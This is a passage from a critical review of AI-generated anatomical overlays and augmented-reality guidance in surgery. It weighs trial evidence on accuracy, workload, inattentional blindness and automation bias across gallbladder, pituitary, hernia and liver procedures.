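A gallbladder study, *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026), found a larger effect. Surgeons removing a gallbladder try to stay above an imaginary line between landmarks on the liver, because the main bile duct lies below it. The study's software colours the tissue below that line as an "alert zone". Ten trainees in their fifth or sixth year after qualifying watched ten-second clips and judged whether a proposed incision point was safe. They were right 58% of the time on plain clips and 90% of the time on marked ones. Their score on questions about the contour of the gallbladder's surface rose from 70% to 92%.

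Half the trainees saw the overlay on one set of five cases and half on the other, so easier cases cannot explain the gain. But everyone watched the plain clips first, so practice may explain some of it. The safety question also seems to have depended on the line that the overlay drew. If so, the 90% mostly shows that trainees can read a line. The paper's discussion gives different figures from its results, with unaided scores of 64% and 62%. The team excluded patients with moderate or severe inflammation, whose anatomy is the hardest to read.

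*Artificial intelligence-supported system of surgical anatomy recognition* reports similar evidence for Eureka. In scenes from stomach surgery, medical students drew their dissection lines closer to the best line when Eureka coloured the connective tissue and pancreas. The improvement was clearest on the side where the anatomy is more complex.

*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026), the review of gallbladder surgery, describes another experiment, this one on recorded material, in which overlays changed 26.9% of surgeons' answers. Assessors judged 70% of the changed answers to be safer, so about 8% of all answers changed without being judged safer.

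### Simulated operations

The London group next tested the overlay on a realistic simulator, which is closer to operating than outlining a still image. In *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, a 2026 preprint, 19 neurosurgeons removed a simulated tumour both with and without the overlay, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The random order and the gap address the problem that surgeons may improve simply by having a second look. Their average score for surgical technique rose from 17.3 without the overlay to 19.8 with it (p = 0.027), with a standard deviation (SD) of about 4 points in each condition.

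Their reported workload also rose, from 22.3 to 26.4 (p = 0.014). The overlay seems to have given them one more thing to attend to, even though their performance improved, whereas developers often expect overlays to reduce mental effort. All 19 participants called the system a useful training tool. However, a technique score does not measure injuries, and two sessions per person are too few to show whether the extra workload would fade with practice.

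For headsets, the closest equivalent is a test on printed livers. Y., B. and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Reality Guidance of a Surgical Scalpel Using Magic Leap*, asked five residents and five experienced surgeons to cut out a mock tumour 2 cm across. Each did this once with a headset that showed the planned cut and the buried tumour on the liver, and once without, in random order. With the headset, the cut deviated from the plan by 2.0 mm on average (SD 0.5) instead of 5.0 mm (SD 1.0), and the task took 32 seconds instead of 55.

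The comparison favours the headset because participants without it had no line to follow. They could feel for the tumour and look at a printout of its rough location, so part of their 5 mm error is the difference between their own plan and the researchers' plan. The width of healthy tissue left around the tumour is a fairer measure. The planned margin was 10 mm, and participants left an average of 8.5 mm (SD 2.3) without the headset and 10.6 mm (SD 1.1) with it. The headset's more consistent margins may matter more than the average, because cutting too close in one place can leave tumour behind.

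A button on the controller let the surgeons switch the overlay off, and some did so briefly to check the phantom without it. The paper does not report how many did this or whether any found a mismatch. Most participants kept all the marks on throughout. Such a check can show that the virtual liver lined up with the edge of the physical one, but not that the overlay showed the buried tumour in the right place. One participant remarked that if the alignment was off, "I'd be following a wrong guide". In this test the alignment was good, with an average target error of 1.7 mm on a motionless phantom.

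The paper is also a weak source. It is a preprint that lists some authors' surnames only as initials. The abstract describes the participants as trainees, but according to the methods section half were experienced surgeons. The guide line is also described as red in one passage and yellow in another. The results are plausible, but another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact figures.

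A registered overlay suits spinal surgery better than liver surgery because bone is rigid. Y. and colleagues cite an earlier test in which Frisk and colleagues used a Magic Leap headset to guide screws into model spines. All the screws went in accurately, with errors comparable to those of conventional navigation. That would make the headset an alternative to existing navigation but not a more accurate one, so any benefit to the patient would have to come from something else, such as a shorter operation or a surgeon who looks away less often.

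### Operations on patients

The London pituitary system reached patients in 2026. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the system could work in an operating theatre. The study enrolled eight patients, and the system ran for six of them. It showed outlines on a second monitor when the team pressed a pedal, mainly just before the surgeon opened the sella. Reviewers scored technique in that phase at 27.2 out of 30 on average, compared with 28.6 in earlier operations without the system. The two operations in which the computer failed to start scored 26 and 28. These scores show no sign of benefit and no clear sign of harm, but six operations by one surgeon's team are too few to show much more.

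The software's accuracy also differed widely between structures. Before the first operation, it had a Dice score of 86.4% for the sella on test patients but 21.8% for the carotid arteries, and it found less than 14% of the arteries' pixels. The first patient's overlay marked only the sella, but the marking covered part of a carotid artery. The team retrained the software between operating sessions and used it for teaching rather than relying on it for decisions.

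Mita, Mineta and colleagues (2026) reported a larger series of operations with Eureka α in *Intraoperative real-time recognition of dissectible layers by artificial intelligence*. They studied keyhole repairs of groin hernias by a single surgeon at a Japanese hospital, which introduced Eureka α in May 2025. The surgeon used it in all 54 eligible operations from then until December. Mita and colleagues matched 53 of these patients by age, sex, weight, health and hernia type with patients from the five years before. The average operation took 38.5 minutes with Eureka α and 49.2 minutes without (p < 0.0001). A rough calculation from the published spreads gives a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 15 minutes for the difference.

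The reduction in operating time is probably real, but Eureka α may not be the cause. Everyone in the comparison group had their operation earlier, some more than five years earlier, and surgeons and their teams get faster with practice. Matching patients by age and weight doesn't correct for this. Comparing with the surgeon's last 50 operations before May 2025, or plotting operating time by date, would have been more informative. Mita and colleagues acknowledge the learning curve and call for randomised trials, but their title describes the software as "useful".

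Two patients in each matched group had complications. With groups this small, the true difference in complication rates could plausibly be about 7 percentage points in either direction, so the study cannot show that operating with Eureka α is as safe as operating without it, let alone safer.

The software's limited accuracy is another reason for caution about what caused the shorter operations. An earlier evaluation, which Mita and colleagues cite, gave a Dice score of 0.46 and found that Eureka α coloured 53% of the connective tissue that annotators had outlined. Together, these figures imply that only about four in ten coloured pixels fell inside the outlines. Even experts outline this tissue differently, so the colouring may still be useful despite the modest score. Mita and colleagues suggest that it may have shortened operations partly by directing the surgeon and the camera assistant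 to the same area, but they did not measure this.

*Augmented-Reality Based Assistive Systems for Critical Medical Procedures* (Javaheri, 2025) describes a headset system for removing pancreatic tumours in open surgery. Javaheri tested the system in clinical trials and treats reduced mental effort and patient outcomes as separate questions. Javaheri also criticises much AR work in medicine for never getting past the laboratory or proof-of-concept stage.

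### Safe and dangerous zones in gallbladder surgery

The case for an overlay is unusually strong in gallbladder removal. Cosma and colleagues cite an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries, which found that visual misperception was the main cause of 97% of them. Typically, the surgeon mistook the main duct for the smaller one they meant to cut. If misperception causes these injuries, marking the anatomy on the image might prevent some of them.

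GoNoGoNet colours tissue green where dissection is safe and red where it is dangerous. During development, its F1 score (equivalent to Dice for pixels) was 0.70 for safe zones and 0.83 for dangerous ones. On outside data, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.80. Overall accuracy there was still 92%, but Cosma and colleagues point out that background pixels can dominate that figure. The software found only 52% of the safe zone. As with the tint on connective tissue, marking too little is the safer error, but surgeons may soon ignore a green area that omits about half of the tissue they could safely dissect.

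Khalid, Laplante and colleagues (2023) ran GoNoGoNet on recordings of 11 operations in which surgeons had injured a bile duct. According to Cosma and colleagues, these surgeons did more of their work outside the green zone than surgeons in 11 control operations. This suggests that the zones are related to safe technique. But the movements that caused the injuries were spread across red, uncoloured and green areas, so in some operations the overlay would have shown green where the surgeon caused the injury. Recordings of past operations also cannot show whether a surgeon would have stopped on seeing a red area.

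A randomised trial in Toronto could answer part of this question. In University Health Network's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, surgeons operate either as usual or with two programs, GoNoGoNet and DeepCVS, running on a theatre monitor. DeepCVS gives written feedback on the "critical view of safety", the stage at which the surgeon has cleared enough tissue to see that only two structures enter the gallbladder. The main outcome is whether the surgeon achieves this view. The registration lists 70 participants, but a description on TrialX gives 10 surgeons or fellows and 50 patients. The planned completion date was 30 July 2026. Cosma and colleagues searched up to 15 August and found no randomised comparison of this kind with clinical outcomes.

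A positive result would be the best evidence so far that an overlay changes how surgeons operate on patients. It would not show that overlays reduce injuries, because major bile duct injuries occur in roughly 0.15 to 0.36% of operations and a trial this size would probably include none. It also could not separate the effect of the coloured zones from that of the written feedback.

Software can also help surgeons through coaching outside the operation. Cosma and colleagues describe a randomised study of 18 surgeons from 10 hospitals in which AI-supported coaching helped them achieve the critical view more often. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* reports a rise from 11% to 78% in what appears to be the same study. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few surgeons, but a live overlay still has to do better than other uses of the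 same technology.

### Do experts gain too?

The experts in the 2024 pituitary study gained 1.2 points on average, about a tenth of the students' gain. One explanation in the paper is that they were already good and had little room to improve. This is only partly convincing, because two consultants agreed with each other at a Dice of 85.2% on a different sample of images, well above the experts' 73.4%. The other explanation is that experts trusted the software less. They left 61% of their drawings unchanged, compared with 31% for students, so they avoided some bad suggestions but also missed some good ones.

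The simulator preprint describes expert performance as "high and stable" and attributes the gain to trainees, but its averages suggest that experts improved too. If all 19 surgeons completed both rounds, the four experts' average must have risen from about 20 points to about 22, not much less than the trainees' gain of 2.6. Four people are too few to settle whether experts benefit, but the preprint is not good evidence that they gain nothing.

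The benefit of an overlay probably depends as much on what it shows as on the surgeon's experience. Experts can often recognise an exposed sella unaided, so a label adds little, but even they cannot see a tumour 3 cm deep in a liver. In the Magic Leap test, a senior surgeon working without the headset cut within 5 mm of the tumour in one place while believing the margin was generous. Y. and colleagues report that experienced surgeons also improved in that test, but by less than the others, although they do not give separate averages. Experts may therefore gain more from a well-registered model of hidden anatomy than from colour on tissue they can already see.

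### Who ran the studies

Most of these results, including those from the pituitary studies, the alert-zone study and the printed-liver test, come from people who built the system they were testing. The 2024 pituitary paper also lists Medtronic, whose platform the participants used to draw their outlines, among its affiliations. Khalid's co-authors include Amin Madani, one of GoNoGoNet's developers. Mita had co-written an earlier paper with the group that developed Eureka α, although Mita's hospital did not develop it.

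Developers almost have to run the early tests themselves, since nobody else has a working copy. But they also choose which frames are clear enough, which patients are too difficult and what counts as the right answer, and each of those choices can favour the overlay. The number of papers can also make the evidence look broader than it is. Cosma and colleagues traced many of the gallbladder reports to a few research programmes and warn against counting them as independent replications.

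As a useful check, the alert-zone team had a surgeon from outside the project redraw the reference outlines, and the software's overlap with them hardly changed (0.706 against 0.703). Other teams could easily do the same, though this does not address the choice of clips, questions or patients.

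## Does an overlay make surgeons miss what it does not mark?

Most tests of overlays score people on the structures that the overlay marks. Surgeons also need to notice things that the overlay does not mark, such as a bleeding vessel at the edge of the picture or a swab left behind a fold of bowel. Four small experiments tested whether AR makes people miss such things. In three, people with marks on their main view noticed fewer unexpected objects than people with a plain view. The fourth found no clear difference. All four used older kinds of overlay, so they are only indirect evidence about marks that AI draws in real time.

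### Looking without noticing

Inattentional blindness means failing to notice something fully visible because attention is on something else. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video and count the passes between players in white shirts. About half don't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) reviewed 14 papers on the problem. In one experiment, radiologists searched CT images for small growths in the lung, and the last set included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth. Of the 24 radiologists, 20 missed it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. A surgeon whose display keeps her eyes on the tissue may therefore still miss what is there.

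Drivers using AR have the same problem. In an on-road study, *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025), drivers using a head-up display looked at an event without responding to it 33 times. They missed 9 events when the AR task made low visual demands and 14 when the demands were medium. However, the drivers seem to have known that they had to respond to events, so these misses may not count as inattentional blindness under the strict definition that Hults and colleagues use, which requires the missed object to be unexpected.

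Even an accurate overlay can make a surgeon miss what it does not mark. If a green line follows a nerve exactly and the surgeon concentrates on keeping her instrument clear of it, she has less attention for everything else in the picture. In laboratory tests, people are also better at noticing unexpected objects that resemble what they are tracking. For example, people tracking black shapes notice an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one. A surgeon tracking a thin, bright outline might likewise be slow to notice blood seeping across red tissue, but this is a guess. An overlay may also save her from searching the tissue for landmarks, when she might have noticed something else.

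An overlay can also physically block the surgeon's view, which is a separate problem from inattention. If an opaque mark covers a bleeding vessel, the surgeon cannot see the vessel. Moving the mark or making it transparent solves this, but transparency does not prevent inattention. *Real-Time Visual Obstruction Detection in Surgical Augmented Reality* (2026) presents software that detects when virtual content blocks the view. Birlo and colleagues warn of both problems, and say that even an accurately placed overlay could slow a surgeon's response to bleeding.

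### The four experiments

In each experiment, the researchers put something out of place in the scene and afterwards asked participants whether they had noticed it. The numbers below are for participants who missed it, calculated from the noticing rates that Hults and colleagues collected.

| Task and participants | Unexpected item | Missed without an overlay | Missed with an overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
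| Steering an endoscope to a target in a cadaver model (32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees) | Screw | 10 of 17 | 14 of 15 |
| | Optic nerve hanging into the sinus | 10 of 17 | 15 of 15 |
| A similar task (50 ear, nose and throat surgeons and residents) | Screw | 10 of 25, with guidance on a second monitor | 17 of 25 |
| | Optic nerve problem | 25 of 25, with guidance on a second monitor | 24 of 25 |
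| Finding an aneurysm in a model head (50 medical students and junior doctors) | Surgical clip | 1 of 10 with no guidance, 6 of 10 with scans on a separate screen | 20 of 30 |
| Watching a video of kidney surgery (73 surgeons and residents) | Swab at the edge | 17 of 24 | 37 of 49 |
| | Suture in the centre | 2 of 24 | 5 of 49 |

The first experiment, by Dixon's group in 2013, has the most striking result. Participants whose display outlined structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves steered more accurately, but 14 of the 15 missed both the screw and the misplaced nerve, compared with 5 of the 17 who had an ordinary picture. If the overlay had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000 (Fisher's exact test). The overlay apparently outlined the optic nerves, yet most participants using it missed the one in an abnormal position. An outline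 shows where a nerve is, but the surgeon still has to notice that it is in the wrong place.

Hults and colleagues argue that a participant who spots one odd object may start looking for others, so the second is no longer unexpected. This objection matters little for this experiment, because only two people with the ordinary picture saw both objects. Twelve noticed at least one, and together they reported 14 sightings.

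The way the researchers questioned participants is a bigger concern. They asked four increasingly specific questions, from whether anything was unusual to whether there was a screw, and only 4 of the 32 participants answered yes to the general one. The much higher rates for the screw and the nerve depend on prompting. In a real operation nobody tells the surgeon what she has overlooked, so the result of 12 out of 17 probably overstates how safe the plain picture was.

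The second experiment showed one group navigation information on the endoscope picture and the other group the same information on a second monitor. More people missed the screw when the information was on the picture, but a gap this size would arise by chance about 9 times in 100. Almost everyone in both groups missed the nerve problem, which was harder to see than in the first experiment. Moving the information to a second monitor may therefore help surgeons notice a conspicuous object like the screw, but it did not help them notice the nerve problem. Unlike in the first experiment, the overlay did not improve navigation, perhaps because both groups had the same information.

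The third experiment, by Marcus and colleagues, suggests that following any guidance may use up attention, whether or not it appears in an overlay. Nine of the 10 participants without guidance noticed the clip, compared with only 14 of the 40 with guidance. Those whose guidance was on a separate screen missed it as often as those with a wire-mesh overlay. This evidence is only suggestive, because each group had just ten people, all new to endoscopy. Every form of guidance also made participants faster and more precise.

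### Is workload the real cause?

The fourth experiment, led by Hughes-Hallett, tested overlays and workload separately. Some participants had to count the movements of two instruments in the video, while the rest only watched. Of the 39 who counted, 36 missed the swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 18 of the 34 who only watched. Counting made almost no difference to whether people noticed the suture in the centre, which about nine in ten did in both groups. The overlay had no significant effect on whether they noticed either object.

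Hughes-Hallett's team suggested that AR had done badly in the earlier experiments because it gave people more to do. Dixon's participants, for instance, had to keep a tracked probe and a reference frame in view of a camera. This is plausible, but the video experiment is weak evidence in favour of overlays. The viewers were not operating and their task did not depend on the marks, so they could ignore them, whereas a surgeon using an outline to decide where to cut cannot. The groups were also so small that an overlay could raise the rate of missed swabs by as much as 25 percentage points without the experiment detecting it.

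Live AI marks do not need a tracked probe, which removes one source of extra work. But neurosurgeons on the London pituitary simulator reported a higher workload with live marks than without. If a higher workload makes people miss things, that result is a good reason to repeat these experiments with live marks, which nobody seems to have done in a published study. The simulator preprint reports better technique, but a surgeon can dissect neatly around a marked artery and still overlook a swab.

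Experience may not protect surgeons much. Dixon's group found no difference between surgeons and trainees, but tested too few people to settle the question. Hults and colleagues cite an analysis of 38 articles in which standard tests of attention and memory barely predicted who would notice an unexpected object, so a hospital probably cannot solve the problem by picking its most attentive surgeons. The reviewers suggest adding a second person with a different task or different expectations. In surgery, an assistant could watch the image without the overlay while the surgeon works with it, although none of the four experiments tested this.

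### On the tissue or on a separate screen

Marks on the main view may draw the surgeon's attention away from the tissue. Moving them to another screen leaves the main view clear, but the surgeon then has to look away from the operation and match the two images mentally.

*Perfect registration leads to imperfect performance* (2019) is the best comparison of overlays and side-by-side guidance for surgical safety. It reports a randomised trial in which 36 experienced surgeons removed gallbladders on a simulator. Some had no guidance, some had guidance beside the operative picture, and some had a perfectly aligned overlay, which is not possible in a real patient. Both guided groups caused fewer perforations and serious complications than the unguided group. The side-by-side group caused fewer than the overlay group and found their guidance less distracting. The overlay group also took longest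 to dissect the area around the gallbladder's duct and artery.

Registration error cannot explain why the overlay did worse, because the alignment was perfect. Distraction is the most likely explanation, but the trial did not include an unexpected object, so it doesn't show that surgeons with the overlay noticed less. It does show that a distracting overlay can still be safer than no guidance.

Looking away also has a disadvantage, and the review *Augmented reality for minimally invasive spinal surgery* lists it among the drawbacks of conventional navigation. The review cites an experiment in which distraction lengthened simulated keyhole tasks by 30 to 40%. I would not use that figure as the effect of a second screen, because being distracted is not the same as glancing at a monitor.

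Stewart and Billinghurst (2016), in *A wearable navigation display can improve attentiveness to the surgical field*, tested more directly how looking away affects what people notice. They put navigation information on a light wearable display, similar to Google Glass, and measured how quickly people responded to small lights that came on at random on a model thigh bone. People responded faster with the wearable display than with a computer monitor, but they took slightly longer to do the task and were slightly less accurate. The display did not align anything with the anatomy, so the study tested a closer second screen rather than an overlay. The participants were also watching for the lights, so the study did not test whether they would notice something unexpected, such as a forgotten screw.

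The type of operation may explain some of the disagreement. A spine surgeon in open surgery has to look up from the patient to see a monitor. In keyhole surgery, the surgeon is already looking at a monitor and needs only a short glance to see a second one next to it. The gallbladder trial, where side-by-side guidance did best, simulated keyhole surgery.

Making the second screen more lifelike does not seem to help much. Dixon, Chan and colleagues, in *Three-dimensional virtual navigation versus conventional image guidance*, asked 37 surgeons and trainees to find landmarks in a cadaver head. The second monitor showed ordinary CT slices for half the landmarks and a 3D view that matched the endoscope's for the other half. The 3D view made no significant difference to accuracy, speed or workload. The researchers did not measure distraction, but they thought it might be a problem and called for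 more research on it.

Eureka puts its marks on a second monitor, as the London pituitary trial did. The second monitor that Dixon's group tested in 2014 showed navigation information, while Eureka's shows a coloured copy of the live picture. If the surgeon glances at the copy but operates from the plain picture, the second monitor may keep the marks from distracting her. But the copy is good enough to operate from, and if she does so, her main view has an overlay.

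A headset can also show the marks to only one eye. In a laboratory study, *Monocular Presentation Attenuates Change Blindness During the Use of Augmented Reality*, people missed fewer changes in a scene with this kind of display. The task was not surgical, and missing a change is related to inattentional blindness but not the same thing.

### How the marks look and when they appear

There is far less evidence on how the marks should look than on where to put them. Only solid and wireframe overlays have been compared for missed objects in more than one experiment. In Marcus's experiment, 8 out of 10 people with a solid overlay missed the clip, compared with 6 out of 10 with a wireframe. In Hughes-Hallett's, 20 out of 25 people with a solid overlay missed the swab, compared with 17 out of 24 with a wireframe. A larger share missed the object with a solid overlay in both experiments, but the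 differences could easily be due to chance, even if the results are pooled.

*Enhanced Surgeons* (Davis, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) began as a study of inattentional blindness and became a broader, preliminary test of overlay design. Twelve volunteers, most of them biomedical engineering students, used keyhole instruments to remove a marble "tumour" from a cardboard liver inside a plastic torso. Each did this three times, with overlays that varied in colour (red, green or blue), opacity (30% or 100%) and form (wireframe or solid). Only one of the 12 noticed a black plastic spider that the researchers had placed in the scene. They chose a spider because people without surgical training did not always recognise a surgical clip as out of place.

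The study had no group without AR, so it cannot show that the overlay made volunteers miss the spider. They were struggling with unfamiliar instruments and might have missed it anyway. Each volunteer also used several designs before the researchers asked about the spider, so the result cannot show whether a fainter or differently coloured overlay would have helped. Neither colour nor form had a significant effect on speed. Some volunteers said that red made the tumour easier to find, but it might also make other things harder to notice.

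The most detailed recent work is about what surgeons prefer. In *Optimising the Usability of AI Driven Augmented Reality Displays of Critical Structures*, a preprint of June 2026, 38 neurosurgeons used a web-based prototype to rank ways of marking structures in pituitary surgery and commented on their choices. There were three things to decide:

- **Design.** The options were an outline, a heatmap, a filled mask or a mark at the structure's centre. Surgeons preferred outlines because they were clear.
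- **Trigger.** The marks could be always visible, appear when the surgeon asked for them, or appear according to the position of an instrument. Surgeons preferred to ask, so that they could control the flow of information and limit distraction.
- **Placement.** The marks could be drawn above or below the surgical instrument. Surgeons preferred them below, so that the instrument stays in front, because this gave them a better sense of space.

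Preferences were similar at all levels of experience. They can help designers build a display that surgeons will be willing to use, but they are poor evidence about missed events, because people are not aware of what they fail to notice. A surgeon who sincerely reports that an outline doesn't distract her may still have overlooked a screw. The preprint recommends testing performance and safety in simulators and patients.

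Marks on request are the most promising of these choices, since the surgeon would see plain tissue for most of the operation. The only test for missed objects was very small, and its result is discouraging. In one of Marcus's groups, a partly transparent overlay appeared on demand, and 6 out of 10 people missed the clip, the same as with the wire mesh that was always on. The two overlays differed in style as well as timing, so the test does not isolate the effect of timing. Another weakness of marks on request is that the surgeon has to suspect that an artery is near before she asks where it is. A mark triggered by the position of her instrument would avoid this. Dixon and colleagues mention an earlier study in which guidance with such proximity alerts reduced mental demand and frustration, but this does not prove that the surgeons noticed more.

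Showing fewer structures might also leave more attention free, but it leaves more anatomy for the surgeon to recognise unaided. In *Evaluating surgeon experience to improve AR in liver surgery*, a thesis that compared new displays with a model of the whole liver, six surgeons preferred a view of just the target structures. This finding, too, is about preference.

None of these studies tested whether showing the software's uncertainty affects what surgeons miss. A heatmap could show the software's confidence in each part of a mark, as Eureka α's varying tint already does, but the outlines that surgeons prefer usually do not. Showing uncertainty probably would not help a surgeon notice a forgotten screw, because software trained to find nerves may give the screw a very low probability of being a nerve. Even a well-calibrated display could therefore leave the screw uncoloured, like any other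 background.

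## Do surgeons follow the system when it is wrong?

A surgeon concentrating on an accurate mark can overlook a screw, and an inaccurate mark can mislead her if she believes it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gave surgeons deliberately wrong marks during a real or simulated operation, so the size of the second risk is unknown. Doctors who read scans often follow wrong computer advice, though less often when they are experienced. The limited evidence from surgeons is more encouraging, at least for senior ones, but it comes from studies that used still pictures.

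### Acting on a false mark, or on no mark

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's suggestions, or on the absence of a suggestion, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which the surgeon acts on a false mark, for example by dividing a nerve that the software has coloured as connective tissue. It also leads to errors of omission, in which the surgeon fails to act because no mark appears, for example by failing to protect a nerve that the software did not colour and cutting through it.

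The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that both errors are familiar from aviation and other monitoring work with older, non-AI automation, and cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, describes automation bias in the white paper *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* as a risk that comes from how people interpret a system's output and not necessarily from flawed code.

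Overlays constantly give surgeons chances to make errors of omission, because most of the picture is unmarked most of the time. Cosma and colleagues note that when the camera has not shown a duct, no output of the gallbladder software they reviewed can establish on its own that the duct is absent.

### A hundred decisions

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a surgeon decides 100 times whether a strand of tissue is safe to cut. Alone, she would get 15 decisions wrong. The system gets 8 wrong, including 2 of those 15. It is therefore right in 13 of the cases she would get wrong, and she follows it in 10 of them. It is wrong in 6 cases she would get right alone, and she follows it in 3 of them.

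| Who is right to begin with | Decisions | What the surgeon does | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 79 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Only the system | 13 | Accepts 10 corrections, rejects 3 | 3 |
| Only the surgeon | 6 | Follows the system in 3, overrules it in 3 | 3 |
| Neither | 2 | Keeps her answer | 2 |

Her errors fall from 15 to 8, but the system caused 3 of the 8, and those three patients would have been better off without it. Whether the system helps overall depends on how serious the errors are. If each of the ten corrections saved only a few minutes of work in the wrong layer and one of the three new errors cut an artery, the system could do more harm than good despite the lower total.

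The total also doesn't show how well she used the system. She accepted 77% of its useful corrections (10 of 13) but rejected only half of its misleading suggestions (3 of 6). *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes a measure of appropriate reliance that separates these two rates. If she had followed the system every time, she would still have made 8 errors, because she would have accepted the three useful corrections she turned down but also made the three mistakes she avoided. If she had accepted every useful correction and rejected every misleading suggestion, she would have made only 2.

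*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers often use a cruder measure, the number of times people agree with the system. In this example, the surgeon ends up agreeing with it 94 times out of 100 and makes 8 errors. If her reliance were perfect, she would accept three more corrections and reject three more misleading suggestions, so she would still agree 94 times but make only 2 errors.

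Researchers can isolate automation bias by counting the cases in which someone first judges correctly and then switches to match a system's wrong output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, traces this method to a 2012 review. The method is stricter than counting every error people make while using a faulty system, because they would have made some of those errors anyway.

### What surgeons do with a wrong answer

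The 2024 pituitary study by Khan and colleagues began with an unaided round, which suits such a count, but the researchers did not plant any errors, so the only errors in the outlines were the software's own.

Williams, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Surgical Scene Recognition*, asked neurosurgeons, anaesthetists and operating-room nurses whether each of 15 still frames from brain surgery showed an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. In the first survey, 230 people answered unaided. Nine months later, 118 people answered with the software's verdict and a heatmap beside each frame, knowing that the software was about 81% accurate. The software made no false detections on these frames, but it missed two of the seven aneurysms. These were the software's own errors, and they tested for errors of omission, because anyone who trusted the software would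 have missed the same two aneurysms.

Senior neurosurgeons mostly did not follow the software when it missed an aneurysm. The 12 who had the software's help made 84 judgements on the frames with an aneurysm and got only 5 wrong. Twenty-four of those judgements were on the two aneurysms that the software missed. Even if all 5 errors were among these 24, the surgeons overruled the software the other 19 times.

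This is the best available sign that experts can resist a false negative, but the test was fairly easy. One of the two aneurysms was in clear view, and 85% of neurosurgeons had recognised it unaided. They also had time to think, and the survey asked about an aneurysm on every frame, whereas nobody prompts a surgeon during an operation to look for a nerve the overlay has failed to mark.

The nurses' results are less reassuring. On frames without an aneurysm, where the software was always right, they scored 57% without it and 69% with it. On frames with an aneurysm, they scored 74% without it and 72% with it. Some nurses may have followed the software when it was wrong, but different groups took the two surveys, and a two-point difference could easily be chance.

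Surgeons also seem too ready to approve written advice that sounds plausible. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a test in which Leon and colleagues asked surgeons to judge five large language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery scenarios. The surgeons could revise their judgements after seeing expert answers. They withdrew approval in 7.6% of ratings and granted it in 2.6%, so by the experts' standard they had wrongly approved about three times as often as they had wrongly rejected. However, they were grading text, not treating patients.

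An experienced surgeon's knowledge of anatomy helps her reject a label on the wrong tissue, but it may help less when a whole model has the right shape and has shifted out of place. *Registration Sanity Check for AR guided Surgical Interventions* tested a method for checking by eye whether an overlay lines up with the head or face. Some components of the error were harder to see than others, and the method did not depend on the user's level of experience.

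Surgeons' opinions of a system, like their preferences about how marks look, do not show whether they would notice a wrong mark. For example, in *AI-based visualization of loose connective tissue as a dissectable layer*, surgeons judged in 99 of 100 ratings that the software made the tissue at least slightly easier to recognise, and in 57 they reported no stress from looking at its display.

### Planted errors in image reading

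Researchers have planted errors more often in radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of automation bias. Dratsch's team asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the team had written them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

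| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misread more than half of those mammograms. The drop in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions overstates the harm done by bad advice, because part of it reflects how much good advice helped on the other mammograms. A comparison with unaided reading would have separated the two effects.

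Other experiments give much lower figures. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8% when it was lower. No single percentage describes how often doctors follow wrong advice, and the *International AI Safety Report* says automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

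Several differences make it risky to apply these numbers to surgery, the most obvious being time pressure. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* states that time pressure amplifies automation bias in surgery, but *Stuck on Suggestions* finds the research ambiguous and suggests that the effect depends on the task. Surgeons' decisions are also harder to reverse. A radiologist can correct a report before anyone acts on it, but a surgeon who has divided a bile duct cannot undo the cut. Accepting a wrong suggestion is therefore more harmful in surgery. This may also make surgeons more careful, but nobody has measured whether it does.

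Feedback from the tissue probably helps the surgeon notice when the system is wrong. Cosma and colleagues describe how she combines the changing picture with touch, earlier scans and her knowledge of how anatomy can vary. If the software colours a nerve as loose connective tissue, she may notice that it does not part under gentle traction, whereas connective tissue would. A radiologist reading a mammogram gets no such feedback. But the feedback can come too late, as bleeding after the cut, and a tumour buried in the liver gives little of it. The tendency to follow wrong advice and the partial protection of experience are therefore likely to extend to surgery, but the percentages in the table do not predict rates in the operating room.

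### Working without AI after getting used to it

Colonoscopy is closer to surgery than mammography is, because the software marks suspected growths on live video while the doctor steers the instrument. Gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov argue in a 2025 letter that doctors who use this software come to look for the marks instead of the growths. They cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors using AI moved their eyes less over the bowel lining and more often mistook normal lining for a growth.

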